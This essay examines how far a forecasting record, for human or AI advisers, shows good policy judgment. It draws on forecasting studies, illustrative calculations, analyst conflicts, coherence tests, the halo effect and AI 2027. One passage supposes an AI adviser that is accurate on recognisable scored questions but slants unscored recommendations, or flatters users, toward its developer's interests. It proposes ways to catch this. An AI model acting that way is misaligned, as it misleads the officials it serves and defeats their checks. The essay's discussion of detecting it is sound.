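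The ten best bots aren't typical, however. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The minister should therefore ask for the forecasting record of the system advising her, since results for AI forecasters in general could greatly overstate its skill.

AI systems have also done well in open competition. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

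It is less certain how far this skill carries over, even to other kinds of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. An AI adviser might therefore match the best humans at predicting whether an incident will happen, but do worse at estimating how likely one would be under the testing rule.

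Acting on a forecast is a further step after making it, and the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested often chose actions that contradicted their own forecasts.

### Picking ventures and playing a business game

Two studies of AI and business test something closer to strategy. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde ran a contest on 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Nearly 20 language models read 500-word summaries of the projects and predicted which of each pair would raise more. Each model saw every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers and asked three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects. The models and the people all answered before the fundraising closed, so no model could have learned the results in training.

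| | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model clearly outperformed the managers. Its lead over the best investor fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and the best of nearly 20 models is more likely to have scored high by luck than the best of three people. Still, most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky model. The models may have had a small advantage because another language model, GPT-5, wrote the summaries.

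General ability didn't reliably lead to good predictions in this contest. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems despite being among the leading models on common tests, and one small Gemma model beat a much larger one. This is another reason not to assume that an AI system good at one kind of judgment will be good at a related one.

The contest measured prediction, which Csaszar and colleagues call "strategic foresight" and say is close to deciding whether to buy or sell. But the researchers supplied the 30 projects and chose the goal, which was the total money raised. An investor would also have to decide how much to stake and whether to look outside the list, and a project that raises a lot of money can still be a poor investment. The betting experiments showed that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money.

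Allen and McDonald (2026) tested choices rather than forecasts by putting language models in a business simulation, where the player makes strategic decisions and the program determines what those decisions earn. Csaszar and colleagues report that the models outperformed human decision-makers. Performance in the simulation is better evidence of strategic judgment than a Brier score, because a player who predicts well but acts badly will do badly in the game.

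But the simulation has well-defined payoffs, so the player doesn't have to work out what success means or persuade anyone to accept that definition. Researchers could build a similar game about the testing rule, with imaginary developers, testers and incidents. To score it, they would have to decide how many months of delay to a useful product are as bad as closing a hospital for a week. An AI adviser that won the game would have shown that it could pursue the researchers' priorities, which might differ from the minister's.

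## How far a forecasting record should raise trust in a recommendation

The minister can't assess her adviser with a realistic game about testing rules, so she has to decide how much the adviser's forecasting record should count in favour of the recommendation. It should usually count for something, but how much depends on how closely forecasting skill correlates with skill at giving advice and on how much the recommendation relies on forecasts.

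### An illustrative calculation

Nobody seems to have measured how closely forecasting skill and strategic judgment correlate in policy advisers, so the numbers here are illustrative rather than estimated.

Suppose the adviser's score is two standard deviations better than the average adviser's, which puts them in about the top 2%. The score has a reliability of 0.8, meaning differences in skill account for 80% of the variation between advisers' scores and luck accounts for the rest. Forecasting skill and skill at advice have a correlation of 0.2.

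1. A score's correlation with the skill behind it is the square root of its reliability, here √0.8 = 0.894.
2. The score's correlation with skill at advice is therefore 0.894 × 0.2 = 0.179.
3. Advisers with this record are, on average, 2 × 0.179 = 0.358 standard deviations better than the average adviser at giving advice.
4. They still differ from one another, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.179²) = 0.984.
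5. Dividing 0.358 by 0.984 gives 0.364. If skill follows a bell curve, 64% of advisers with this record give better advice than the average adviser.

Without any record, the chance would be 50%. If the correlation between the skills is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the same steps give 90%.

Both correlations have some basis in the tests by Mellers and colleagues, who found an average correlation of 0.20 between separate standards of good judgment and a correlation of 0.60 between one combined test score and being a superforecaster. But those were tests of reasoning, so the right figure for advice could be outside that range. Also, if most advice about AI laws is poor, an adviser can easily beat the average and still be wrong.

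### How long accuracy lasts

The calculation also assumed a reliability of 0.8. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects evidence on how well a forecaster's past accuracy predicts later accuracy, and the results vary a lot.

The highest figure comes from 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone. Researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21 and found a correlation of about 0.75 between accuracy on the two halves. By the standard formula, a full record, with twice as many questions, would have a reliability of about 0.85, so 0.8 is reasonable for a record of about 40 questions.

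But both halves came from the same months, so the correlation doesn't show whether skill lasts. When researchers compared forecasters' places on the leaderboard from one season to the next, they found correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44, and in prediction markets, where earnings determined the ranking, 0.25 and 0.18. Himmelstein and colleagues studied a later American tournament and compared accuracy on separate sets of questions. The correlation was 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 paid online workers. These studies differ in their participants, scoring methods and numbers of questions, which probably explains some of the range. (Kokotajlo's figure of 0.65 from year to year is higher than all of these except the 0.75.)

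A value of 0.8 is therefore on the high side for a decision about next year. The table shows the same calculation with the two figures from Himmelstein and colleagues. Each percentage is the chance that an adviser who scores two standard deviations above average gives better advice than the average adviser.

| Reliability of the record | Skills correlate at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
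| 0.36 | 60% | 69% | 78% |
| 0.54 | 62% | 73% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 78% | 90% |

If forecasting skill and strategic judgment correlate at only 0.2, more than doubling the reliability of the forecasting record adds four points. Another hundred scored forecasts would make an adviser's record more reliable, but the minister is mostly uncertain about the correlation.

Some older results suggest that a correlation of 0.6 between forecasting and advice is optimistic. Tetlock's early study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein also cover, found a correlation of 0.39 between experts' calibration inside their own field and outside it, and 0.31 for their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Luck lowers such correlations. If each calibration score had a reliability of 0.6, the correlation between the underlying skills would be 0.39/0.6 = 0.65. So a correlation of 0.6 would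 mean that advising a minister is about as similar to forecasting as forecasting in one field is to forecasting in another.

### Analysts who both forecast and recommend

Researchers can score both skills in one profession, stock-market analysis, because analysts forecast companies' earnings and also recommend buying, holding or selling the shares.

Loh and Mian (2006), in *Do accurate earnings forecasts facilitate superior investment recommendations?*, compared each analyst's earnings forecast error on a company with the average error of other analysts covering it. They judged a recommendation by how the shares performed while it was in force, compared with the shares of similar-sized companies or the whole market. In the 2004 version of the paper, they report that recommendations from the most accurate fifth of analysts earned 1.27% a month more than those from the least accurate fifth,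 or about 16% a year. Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Lured by the Consensus*, also find that more accurate analysts make better recommendations, and that investors don't make full use of this advantage.

This is good evidence that a forecasting record can be some guide to the quality of advice. But we can't calculate the missing correlation from a difference in returns without knowing how much analysts' returns vary. The setting is also unusually favourable, because an analyst has a short list of options, everyone agrees that a higher return is better, and earnings are a large part of what makes a share valuable.

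Forecasting accuracy is weaker evidence of good recommendations when the thing being forecast matters less to the decision. Ertimur, Sunder and Sunder (2007) found in *Measure for Measure* that analysts who forecast earnings accurately gave more profitable recommendations only for companies whose earnings were relevant to their value. Similarly, an adviser's record of predicting AI models' test scores should raise the minister's trust in the recommendation if test scores are a good guide to the danger, but much less if the danger depends on who uses the models and how.

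Even in theory, better forecasts don't always bring better results. *On the relation between forecast precision and trading profitability of financial analysts* (2014) shows that in a market where several analysts receive related information, profit doesn't necessarily rise as forecasts become more precise.

### One strong part among six

We can also treat the recommendation as sound only if all six parts of a good decision are sound, from the frame to the commitment. If each part has a 70% chance of being sound, and the parts are independent, the chance that all six are sound is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If an excellent record raises the forecasting part's chance to 95%, the chance for all six rises to 0.7⁵ × 0.95, or about 16%. Perfect forecasts would raise it only to about 17%.

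The totals are low partly because they depend on how many parts the decision is divided into. Dividing it into 12 parts instead of six, each with the same 70% chance, would give a total of about 1%. Flawed advice can also still be right, particularly when there are only two options. If it picks the better option half the time, the excellent record raises the chance of a correct recommendation from 56% to 58%.

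The result also changes if the parts are correlated. If half of all advisers are strong, with a 90% chance of getting each part right, and half are weak, with a 50% chance, the average for each part is still 70%.

| | Independent parts | Strong and weak advisers |
|---|---|---|
| All six parts are sound | 12% | 27% |
| The other five are sound, before the minister checks the forecasting | 17% | 31% |
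| The other five are sound, after she finds that the forecasting is | 17% | 39% |

If each part of the advice is right or wrong independently of the others, the minister can infer nothing about the rest from good forecasting. But if some advisers are strong overall and others weak, good forecasting is a sign that she has a strong one. This raises the chance that the rest of the advice is right by eight points, which is a useful gain, but there is still a 61% chance that something else is wrong.

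In both versions, she would learn more by examining the part she trusts least. Suppose the options have a 30% chance of being sound and each of the other parts has a 70% chance, so the whole chain has a 5% chance. Raising the chance for the options by 25 points brings the total to about 9%, while raising the chance for the forecasts by the same amount brings it to about 7%.

### Would a different forecast change the advice?

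The minister can find out how much the recommendation depends on forecasting with a reversal test, which varies the forecast over its plausible range to see whether the recommendation changes.

Her advisers expect the testing rule to cut the risk of a serious incident by 6 percentage points. When she asks for the smallest and largest plausible cuts, they say 2 and 8. The rule breaks even when the cut in risk equals the rule's cost divided by the harm of an incident, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how she weighs that cost against that harm.

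| Harm of an incident, compared with the rule's cost | Cut in risk needed to break even | Recommendation if the cut is between 2 and 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 points | Reject the rule throughout |
| 30 times | 3.3 points | Reject it near the bottom of the range, adopt it above 3.3 |
| 200 times | 0.5 points | Adopt the rule throughout |

At 30 times, forecasting skill matters because a forecaster who can distinguish a cut of 2 points from a cut of 6 can tell the minister whether to adopt the rule. At 200 times, even the most pessimistic forecast in the range supports the rule. The minister's view of the stakes has then settled the decision, and the adviser's record gives her almost no reason to trust the recommendation more. Anyone who disputes the recommendation should argue about whether an incident would be 200 times as bad. For this range of forecasts, forecasting can change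 the recommendation only if the ratio is between 12.5 and 50.

The test is only as reliable as the range, and advisers tend to make their ranges too narrow. The minister could base her range on how wrong similar forecasts have been. In the trial of novices doing laboratory work, forecasters expected language models to raise the success rate by 15 points, but the measured difference was slightly negative. Given an error that large, she might widen the range for her rule to run from −1 to 8 points, since a rule could make things worse, for example if testers leaked a model. Even a ratio of 200 then doesn't settle the recommendation, which reverses if the cut is below 0.5 points. At very high stakes, she needs an adviser who can tell whether the rule helps at all, and a record of predicting events is weak evidence of that ability.

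### Whether a bad record should count for more

The two calculations differ on whether a bad record should lower trust more than a good one raises it. In the first, the two effects are equal. When the skills correlate at 0.2, an adviser whose record is two standard deviations below average has a 36% chance of giving better advice than average, which is as far below 50% as the 64% for a good record is above it. In the second, a bad record has the larger effect. If it lowers the chance of sound forecasts from 70% to 30%, the chance for the whole chain falls from 12% to 5%, a loss of seven points, while an excellent record adds only four.

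Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic, since 70% leaves more room to fall than to rise. Another part is that a bad forecast is enough to make a recommendation that depends on it wrong, while a good forecast can't make up for a missing option or the wrong frame. A bad record should therefore usually lower the minister's trust in a recommendation by more than a good record raises it, provided the recommendation fails the reversal test. If the recommendation would stay the same across the whole range, a bad record hardly matters.

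A bad record should lower trust in an adviser's recommendations only to the extent that it reflects poor forecasting skill. A few surprising events can ruin a short record, and an adviser who answers hard questions will look worse than one who answers easy ones unless the scoring compares advisers on the same questions.

Even then, the minister shouldn't necessarily dismiss the adviser. Forecasts are the easiest part of advice to replace, because she can keep the adviser's options and get the probabilities from someone else. But if an excellent forecaster overlooks the best option, the minister might never notice that it is missing.

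A weak forecaster can also improve a strong forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. On 4,974 questions, the best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts'. But combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones gave a score 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone, because the models sometimes disagreed in useful ways. Showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved its contribution. The minister should therefore ask a second adviser for a number before revealing the first adviser's 10%.

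### Ability and good faith

The calculations so far assume that the adviser is trying to help. An adviser can forecast accurately and still recommend what serves someone else's interests, and stock analysts are a well-documented example.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, distinguished analysts who were too optimistic from those with a motive to mislead. An analyst who honestly overrates a company should publish both a positive recommendation and a high earnings forecast, while a strategic analyst, who means to mislead, publishes an overly positive recommendation with a less optimistic forecast. They found that the second pattern was common and was associated with conflicts of interest. According to a summary by CFA Institute (2014), analysts whose firms had business ties to a company recommended it more favorably than other analysts did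 and were slower to downgrade it, but issued at least as many negative earnings forecasts about it.

An analyst who distorts recommendations could still forecast well. In *Measure for Measure*, accurate forecasts went with more profitable "buy" recommendations only among analysts without conflicts of interest. An adviser's fame is little protection against distorted advice either. CFA Institute reports that "all-star" status didn't predict which analysts would distort their advice, while pressure from investment banking and a history of distortion were strong predictors.

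The same separation matters for an AI adviser, which might have been built by a company that the testing rule would affect. Its developers can train it on thousands of forecasting questions with known answers. They have no similar set of laws with known best choices, so they are more likely to rely on people's ratings of its advice, which can reward advice that sounds good or agrees with the user. Tournament questions are also easy to recognise by their closing dates and exact rules for deciding the answer, so a system could be careful on those and slanted elsewhere, whether or not anyone intended this. Accuracy on scored questions therefore doesn't show that its unscored recommendations serve the minister.

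She can adapt the test for analysts. For each of 40 past or invented decisions, she asks the AI for its forecasts, combines them with her own view of the stakes, works out what they imply she should do, and compares that with the AI's recommendation. For the testing rule, a cut of 6 points and a ratio of 30 imply adopting it, so a recommendation to reject it would be a mismatch. Suppose she finds 10 mismatches. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour the company that built the AI and sometimes go against it. If nine of the 10 favour the company, something is probably wrong, because chance alone would produce nine or more in its favour only about 1% of the time.

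This catches only an adviser whose forecasts and recommendations disagree. It misses one who also slants the forecasts, particularly the unscorable ones about policy effects. The minister could make such slanting harder to hide by asking again in a fresh conversation, changing only which company would bear the cost of a rule. She could also score the forecasts that appear in ordinary briefings, where the adviser has less reason to expect scoring.

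### Checks that need no outcomes

The minister can compare forecasts with recommendations, and make other checks, before the outcomes are known. This is useful when a decision is due this year.

One test is whether an adviser's probabilities are consistent with one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this result to test 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

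Each model received a share's returns over the previous 60 days and answered questions about the next day, each in a separate session. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The last number should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. If each bet paid $1, someone who bought the first two at those prices and sold the third would gain 3.34 cents whatever the share did, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar of bets. A program searched all the answers for the largest guaranteed profit per dollar, which is zero for a perfectly coherent forecaster.

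The profits ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but they came in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. People who are more coherent also seem to forecast more accurately. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.39 and 0.50 between forecasters' accuracy and their results on two versions of a separate coherence test.

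In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, irrelevant remarks could make its answers much less coherent. Two of the worst were that the person asking felt optimistic and that they had a gut feeling of 70%. A real news headline about the company also increased the incoherence. Asking all 14 questions together nearly removed it. A minister who wants usable numbers should therefore ask related questions together, but should ask them separately when testing an adviser.

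Suppose she applies the test and her adviser gives a 50% chance that parliament will adopt the rule, a 4% chance of an incident if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of an incident should then be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%. If the adviser says 10% in a separate conversation, that is inconsistent with the other answers, and she can ask right away which one the adviser wants to change. Andrews and Sarkar applied the test to share returns two, five and ten years ahead, so it can also check forecasts of the distant events that matter most in arguments about AI, without waiting for those events.

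An AI that fails the coherence test badly on the minister's questions gives her a reason to distrust its forecasts, but one that passes still needs a track record. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent, and so is an adviser who has invented a consistent set of numbers to support a conclusion. The experiment also covered only share returns, and the accuracy scores might be too high for some models whose training data ran past the dates in question.

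Another quick check is to compare an adviser's forecasts with those of other forecasters. Among the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, those whose forecasts were closer to the group's combined forecast on one set of questions tended to be more accurate on another set, with a correlation of 0.60. Himmelstein and colleagues found that scores based on this closeness were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. That makes sense, because the method penalises anyone who is right when the group is wrong. It also rewards an AI that copies the group.

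None of this tests how an adviser frames the problem or chooses options. To test that, the minister could compare several advisers' work blind. Each adviser would write down what the problem is, which options deserve attention and why, before seeing anyone else's answer. An official would remove the names, the forecasting records and any sign of whether the author was a person or an AI. Two or more readers would then separately judge which options differed in what they would change, which important objectives each paper left out, and whether its reasons supported its recommendation. They would see the records only after judging the papers, so an excellent Brier score couldn't be the reason they preferred one.

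The readers might still prefer fluent writing to good reasoning, which could give AI advisers an unfair advantage. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in forecasters' written explanations, comparisons with similar past cases correlated with accuracy more strongly than length did, and talking a lot about the future correlated with worse forecasts. Those were explanations of predictions, so the same signs may not identify good policy advice. To check her readers, the minister could slip in a well-written paper with a serious flaw, such as a rule that her ministry has no power to enforce. If they rank it first, she will know not to rely on their rankings.

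## Where a forecasting record is mistaken for strategic judgment

Hiding the forecasting records from the minister's readers guards against the halo effect, in which people let their general impression of a person change how they judge that person's particular qualities.

### The halo effect

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 psychology students one of two short interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a French accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion with his students. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

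Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, while the great majority of the second group found it irritating. To check that he hadn't simply looked friendlier in the warm interview, the researchers showed the videos without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. (The silent videos couldn't show whether his accent had stayed the same.)

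The researchers asked some of the students whether liking or disliking him had affected their other ratings, and most said no. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, in which they misjudge qualities they could assess directly. The weak kind can be reasonable. If forecasting skill and skill at giving advice correlate at 0.2, the minister can start by assuming a 64% chance that an adviser with an excellent forecasting record gives better advice than average.

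The strong kind makes her count the record twice. Suppose the adviser's paper doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the testing rule, and that this gap is twice as common in worse-than-average advice as in better-than-average advice. Noticing it should lower her estimate from 64% to 47%. If she excuses the gap as a sensible simplification because of the record, she stays at 64%. If the record also makes the whole paper impress her, and she treats that impression as new evidence that is twice as common in better-than-average advice, she ends up at 78%.

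Nisbett and Wilson also describe an earlier experiment in which the task was closer to reading a policy paper. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. Neither experiment involved forecasters, so it is only a plausible guess that a good Brier score has the same effect on ministers.

### Good researchers and good strategists

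AI researchers' technical expertise also seems to win them undue trust on strategic questions. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Neel Nanda describes giving talks on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Audiences ask him whether this research will help make advanced AI safe, and whether it matters if some laboratories don't take safety seriously. He thinks they give his answers far too much weight.

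Nanda's main reason is that researchers get much more feedback than strategists. An experiment can show a researcher that an idea was wrong, but someone with a bad view of the long-term future may never see enough evidence to abandon it. Strategy also requires knowledge that most researchers don't need, such as what governments would pay for safety or whether they would take over AI development. Nanda calls a good research record weak evidence of good strategic views in his summary and moderate evidence later, and it is hard to be more precise without data.

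The argument applies at least as strongly to forecasters, who get even clearer feedback than researchers do. An adviser who became skilled by checking hundreds of answers may be especially likely to do worse when there are none to check.

Nanda urges people to ask what evidence they have that someone is good at strategy, but the question is hard to answer. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that he hadn't found much better evidence than a good record of non-trivial predictions and a coherent model of the world. A reader who works in AI policy also thought forecasting success was an acceptable guide, but said it was hard to use because many strategic questions take a long time to settle. This reader gave more weight to people who had influenced policy or spotted something important years before others did. Someone replied that many influential politicians have been incompetent in other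 ways, and that spotting something early is a kind of successful forecast. The reader agreed with the second point, but added that a Brier score wouldn't capture that kind of forecast.

Another commenter objected that the public has no realistic alternative to trusting researchers, since even other researchers can't reliably tell who is good at strategy. That may be true, but someone else observed that people can keep listening to the same advisers and still become less certain of what they hear. Even if the minister can't get a better adviser, lowering her confidence in the recommendation from 90% to 64% gives her more reason to choose a rule she can reverse.

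One commenter doubted that audiences were confusing forecasting skill with strategic judgment, since people also ask actors and athletes about geopolitics, probably because they are famous. Nobody in the discussion had measured how often either explanation, confusion or fame, is right.

### From forecast to policy credential

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, the year before ChatGPT launched. According to the project's *AI 2027*, the post correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, chain of thought (in which models write out their reasoning) and inference scaling (giving models more computing power when they answer).

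Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander wrote as a member of the project, says Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

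This is impressive, but it is a different kind of record from a tournament score. The post was a story that didn't give a probability for each event, so nobody can calculate its Brier score, and anyone counting its successes has to decide what qualifies. Alexander counted the export controls as an error because the date was wrong, while on a podcast about the project they were counted as a success. One reader wondered whether the post would have seemed fairly ordinary to someone following AI closely enough in 2021. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland had a more conventional record, having ranked first in RAND's forecasting programme.

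In April 2025, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* column, mentioned Lifland's record and said a number of Kokotajlo's predictions had proved prescient. Citing these records was reasonable because the scenario was also a forecast. The columnist also expressed doubts and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence.

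*The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states that its scenario aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people broadly took it as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI, though this is only one critic's impression.

The critic's main example is the US vice-president, JD Vance. After interviewing Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance, who said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". One reader thought the scenario had failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, because he worried that a pause would help China. Another thought it was remarkable that a vice-president had discussed a pause at all. Vance's remark doesn't show that Kokotajlo's record persuaded him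 of anything.

The forecasting record was used more directly to support a policy in July 2026, when the group published Plan A, its proposal for an international slowdown. Alexander's blog introduced the plan by calling Kokotajlo's accuracy eerie, and Axios noted that Vance had read the earlier scenario. Nobody seems to have tested whether this made people trust the plan more.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the group isn't confident that Plan A is the best plan, only that it is the least bad one they know of. He admits that they could have made clearer which parts are recommendations. Apart from a list of key proposals, the scenario is meant as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted those proposals. For example, the US government in the scenario pays a dividend to everyone in the world, but pays foreigners less than Americans.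 Kokotajlo recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the smaller payment to foreigners is a prediction. He would prefer equal payments in the long run. A reader who knew only that he was a good forecaster could easily mistake the unequal payments for his advice.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what happened.

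| | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a change that takes 13 months in the scenario would take about 20. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

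This is a good result for such specific predictions, though the forecasters graded themselves and reported a pace of progress rather than a Brier score. The first year was also the easiest to predict. *AI 2027* explains that its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends and is much better grounded than the later forecast, in which AI starts to speed up its own development. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that nobody can grade a claim that a model was "aligned" until something goes wrong.

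The results are therefore much stronger evidence of Kokotajlo's ability to predict the speed of AI than of his ability to design a treaty. Plan A depends on whether governments would keep an agreement and whether inspectors would catch cheating. The smaller lead is probably the result in the table that matters most for strategy, because a company six months ahead could spend three months on safety and stay in front, but a company one month ahead would lose its lead.

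By July 2026, Kokotajlo thought that events were still roughly following *AI 2027*, but that AI was behaving somewhat worse than he had expected and the political situation was somewhat better. The leading company captures the US administration in the scenario, whereas the real administration had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic. He called these changes slight, but a plan for governments depends heavily on getting the politics right.

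Some of the scenario's reputation for being wrong comes from its title. Alexander said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI abilities had already moved to 2028, and that other members of the team expected it later. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 a 15% chance each, and spreads the other 50% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 80% chance that the explosion doesn't happen in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland adds that the group wrote a detailed story knowing that a vaguer one would have been more likely to come true.

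When Kokotajlo later pushed his dates back, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Good forecasters are supposed to revise their estimates when they learn more, and a revision looks like a retreat only if people have been treating the forecast as a political position.

### Misleading names

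The Good Judgment Project was led by psychologists, who often use "judgment" to mean estimating what is true or likely. Agrawal and his fellow economists use it to mean working out the stakes. A minister who hears that her adviser has "good judgment" could reasonably think the phrase covers both, but the forecasting tournaments scored only the probabilities.

The term "strategic foresight" is similarly broad. In the study of Kickstarter projects, it meant predicting which of two projects would raise more money. The researchers explained exactly what they measured, but an official who reads only that an AI system beat managers at strategic foresight might expect the system to be good at planning.

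People also describe good decisions as good forecasts. Astral Codex Ten introduces the investor Jonas Vollmer, another member of Kokotajlo's team, by calling his firm's early investment in Anthropic a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting." To make that investment, the firm probably had to forecast well, but also to find the company, get access to the deal and decide how much to risk.

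There is no evidence here that any of these names has led a government to a bad decision. When an adviser cites "judgment" or "foresight" as a credential, the minister can avoid the problem by asking what the adviser predicted and how the predictions were scored.

### Forecasts that governments didn't use

Some supporters of forecasting have expected better forecasts to lead governments to better decisions. A former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs a forecasting organisation, thinks this is naive. He has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. If an official sent a minister a bare percentage, the minister's private office or a senior official would probably send it back as too technical.

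He says that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so an accurate answer to someone else's question is of little use to them. People building AI forecasting tools have likewise told him that their users would rather have help finding the right questions than another probability.

The adviser also reports that the British government and US intelligence each closed their internal forecasting markets. Another writer, who studies the future for decision-makers, says that Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. These closures don't prove that the forecasts were useless. A government might close a useful scheme to save money, or because it embarrassed people whose predictions had been wrong. Both writers also have alternatives to promote, and neither compares similar decisions made with and without forecasts, which would be necessary to find out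 whether the forecasts helped.

The second writer's explanation is that forecasters usually answer questions for spectators. In a takeover battle for Warner, people could bet on which bidder would win, but a large shareholder cared more about how the deal would affect its shares. A forecast of whether parliament will pass an AI bill has the same limitation for the minister. An investor could use it, but the minister is deciding whether to propose the bill.

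The case for forecasting is that ministers rely on predictions anyway. A minister who adopts the testing rule assumes it will do some good, and nobody can challenge that assumption unless someone states it. The former Treasury adviser still teaches forecasting for this reason. In his experience, it helps most when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

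For example, two officials might both tell the minister that outside tests "could help", when one thinks the tests would prevent 70% of incidents and the other thinks 30%. If the risk of an incident is 10% without the rule, they expect the rule to reduce it by 7 and 3 percentage points respectively. If an incident is 20 times as bad as the rule, the rule has to reduce the risk by at least 5 points to be worthwhile, so the first official should support it and the second should oppose it. Averaging their estimates would put the rule exactly at break-even and hide the disagreement. The minister would do better to ask why they differ and look for evidence on that.

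Defenders can also point to organisations that have linked forecasts to their own decisions. One commenter on the adviser's account mentions an animal welfare fund that forecasts the results of its grants. A funder can use such forecasts directly, because they are about what its own decisions will achieve. But this is a single example, and the adviser says that even organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, struggle to use it in their decisions.

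### The opposite mistake

Officials can also reject a good forecast because the forecaster has never worked in government. This is the halo error in reverse, because it treats weakness in one skill as evidence of weakness in the other. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters without special expertise were about as accurate as the subject experts on questions that have since resolved. An official who has spent 20 years passing laws may know far more than these superforecasters about drafting a testing rule and still be worse at predicting what AI models will be able to do next year.

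Inexperience matters for some forecasts. A forecaster who doesn't know that testers will need security clearance may predict a start date for testing that is six months too early. The minister should keep the forecaster's estimate of AI progress but ask an experienced official to correct the start date.

Other people dismiss forecasts because of who would benefit from them. One critic of *AI 2027* argued that its shakiest assumptions would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if they were true, so people had a strong incentive to make them persuasive. This is a good reason to check the assumptions, but it can't show that they are false. You would expect an investment pitch to exaggerate revenue, for instance, but the scenario's revenue forecast for 2025 turned out slightly too low.

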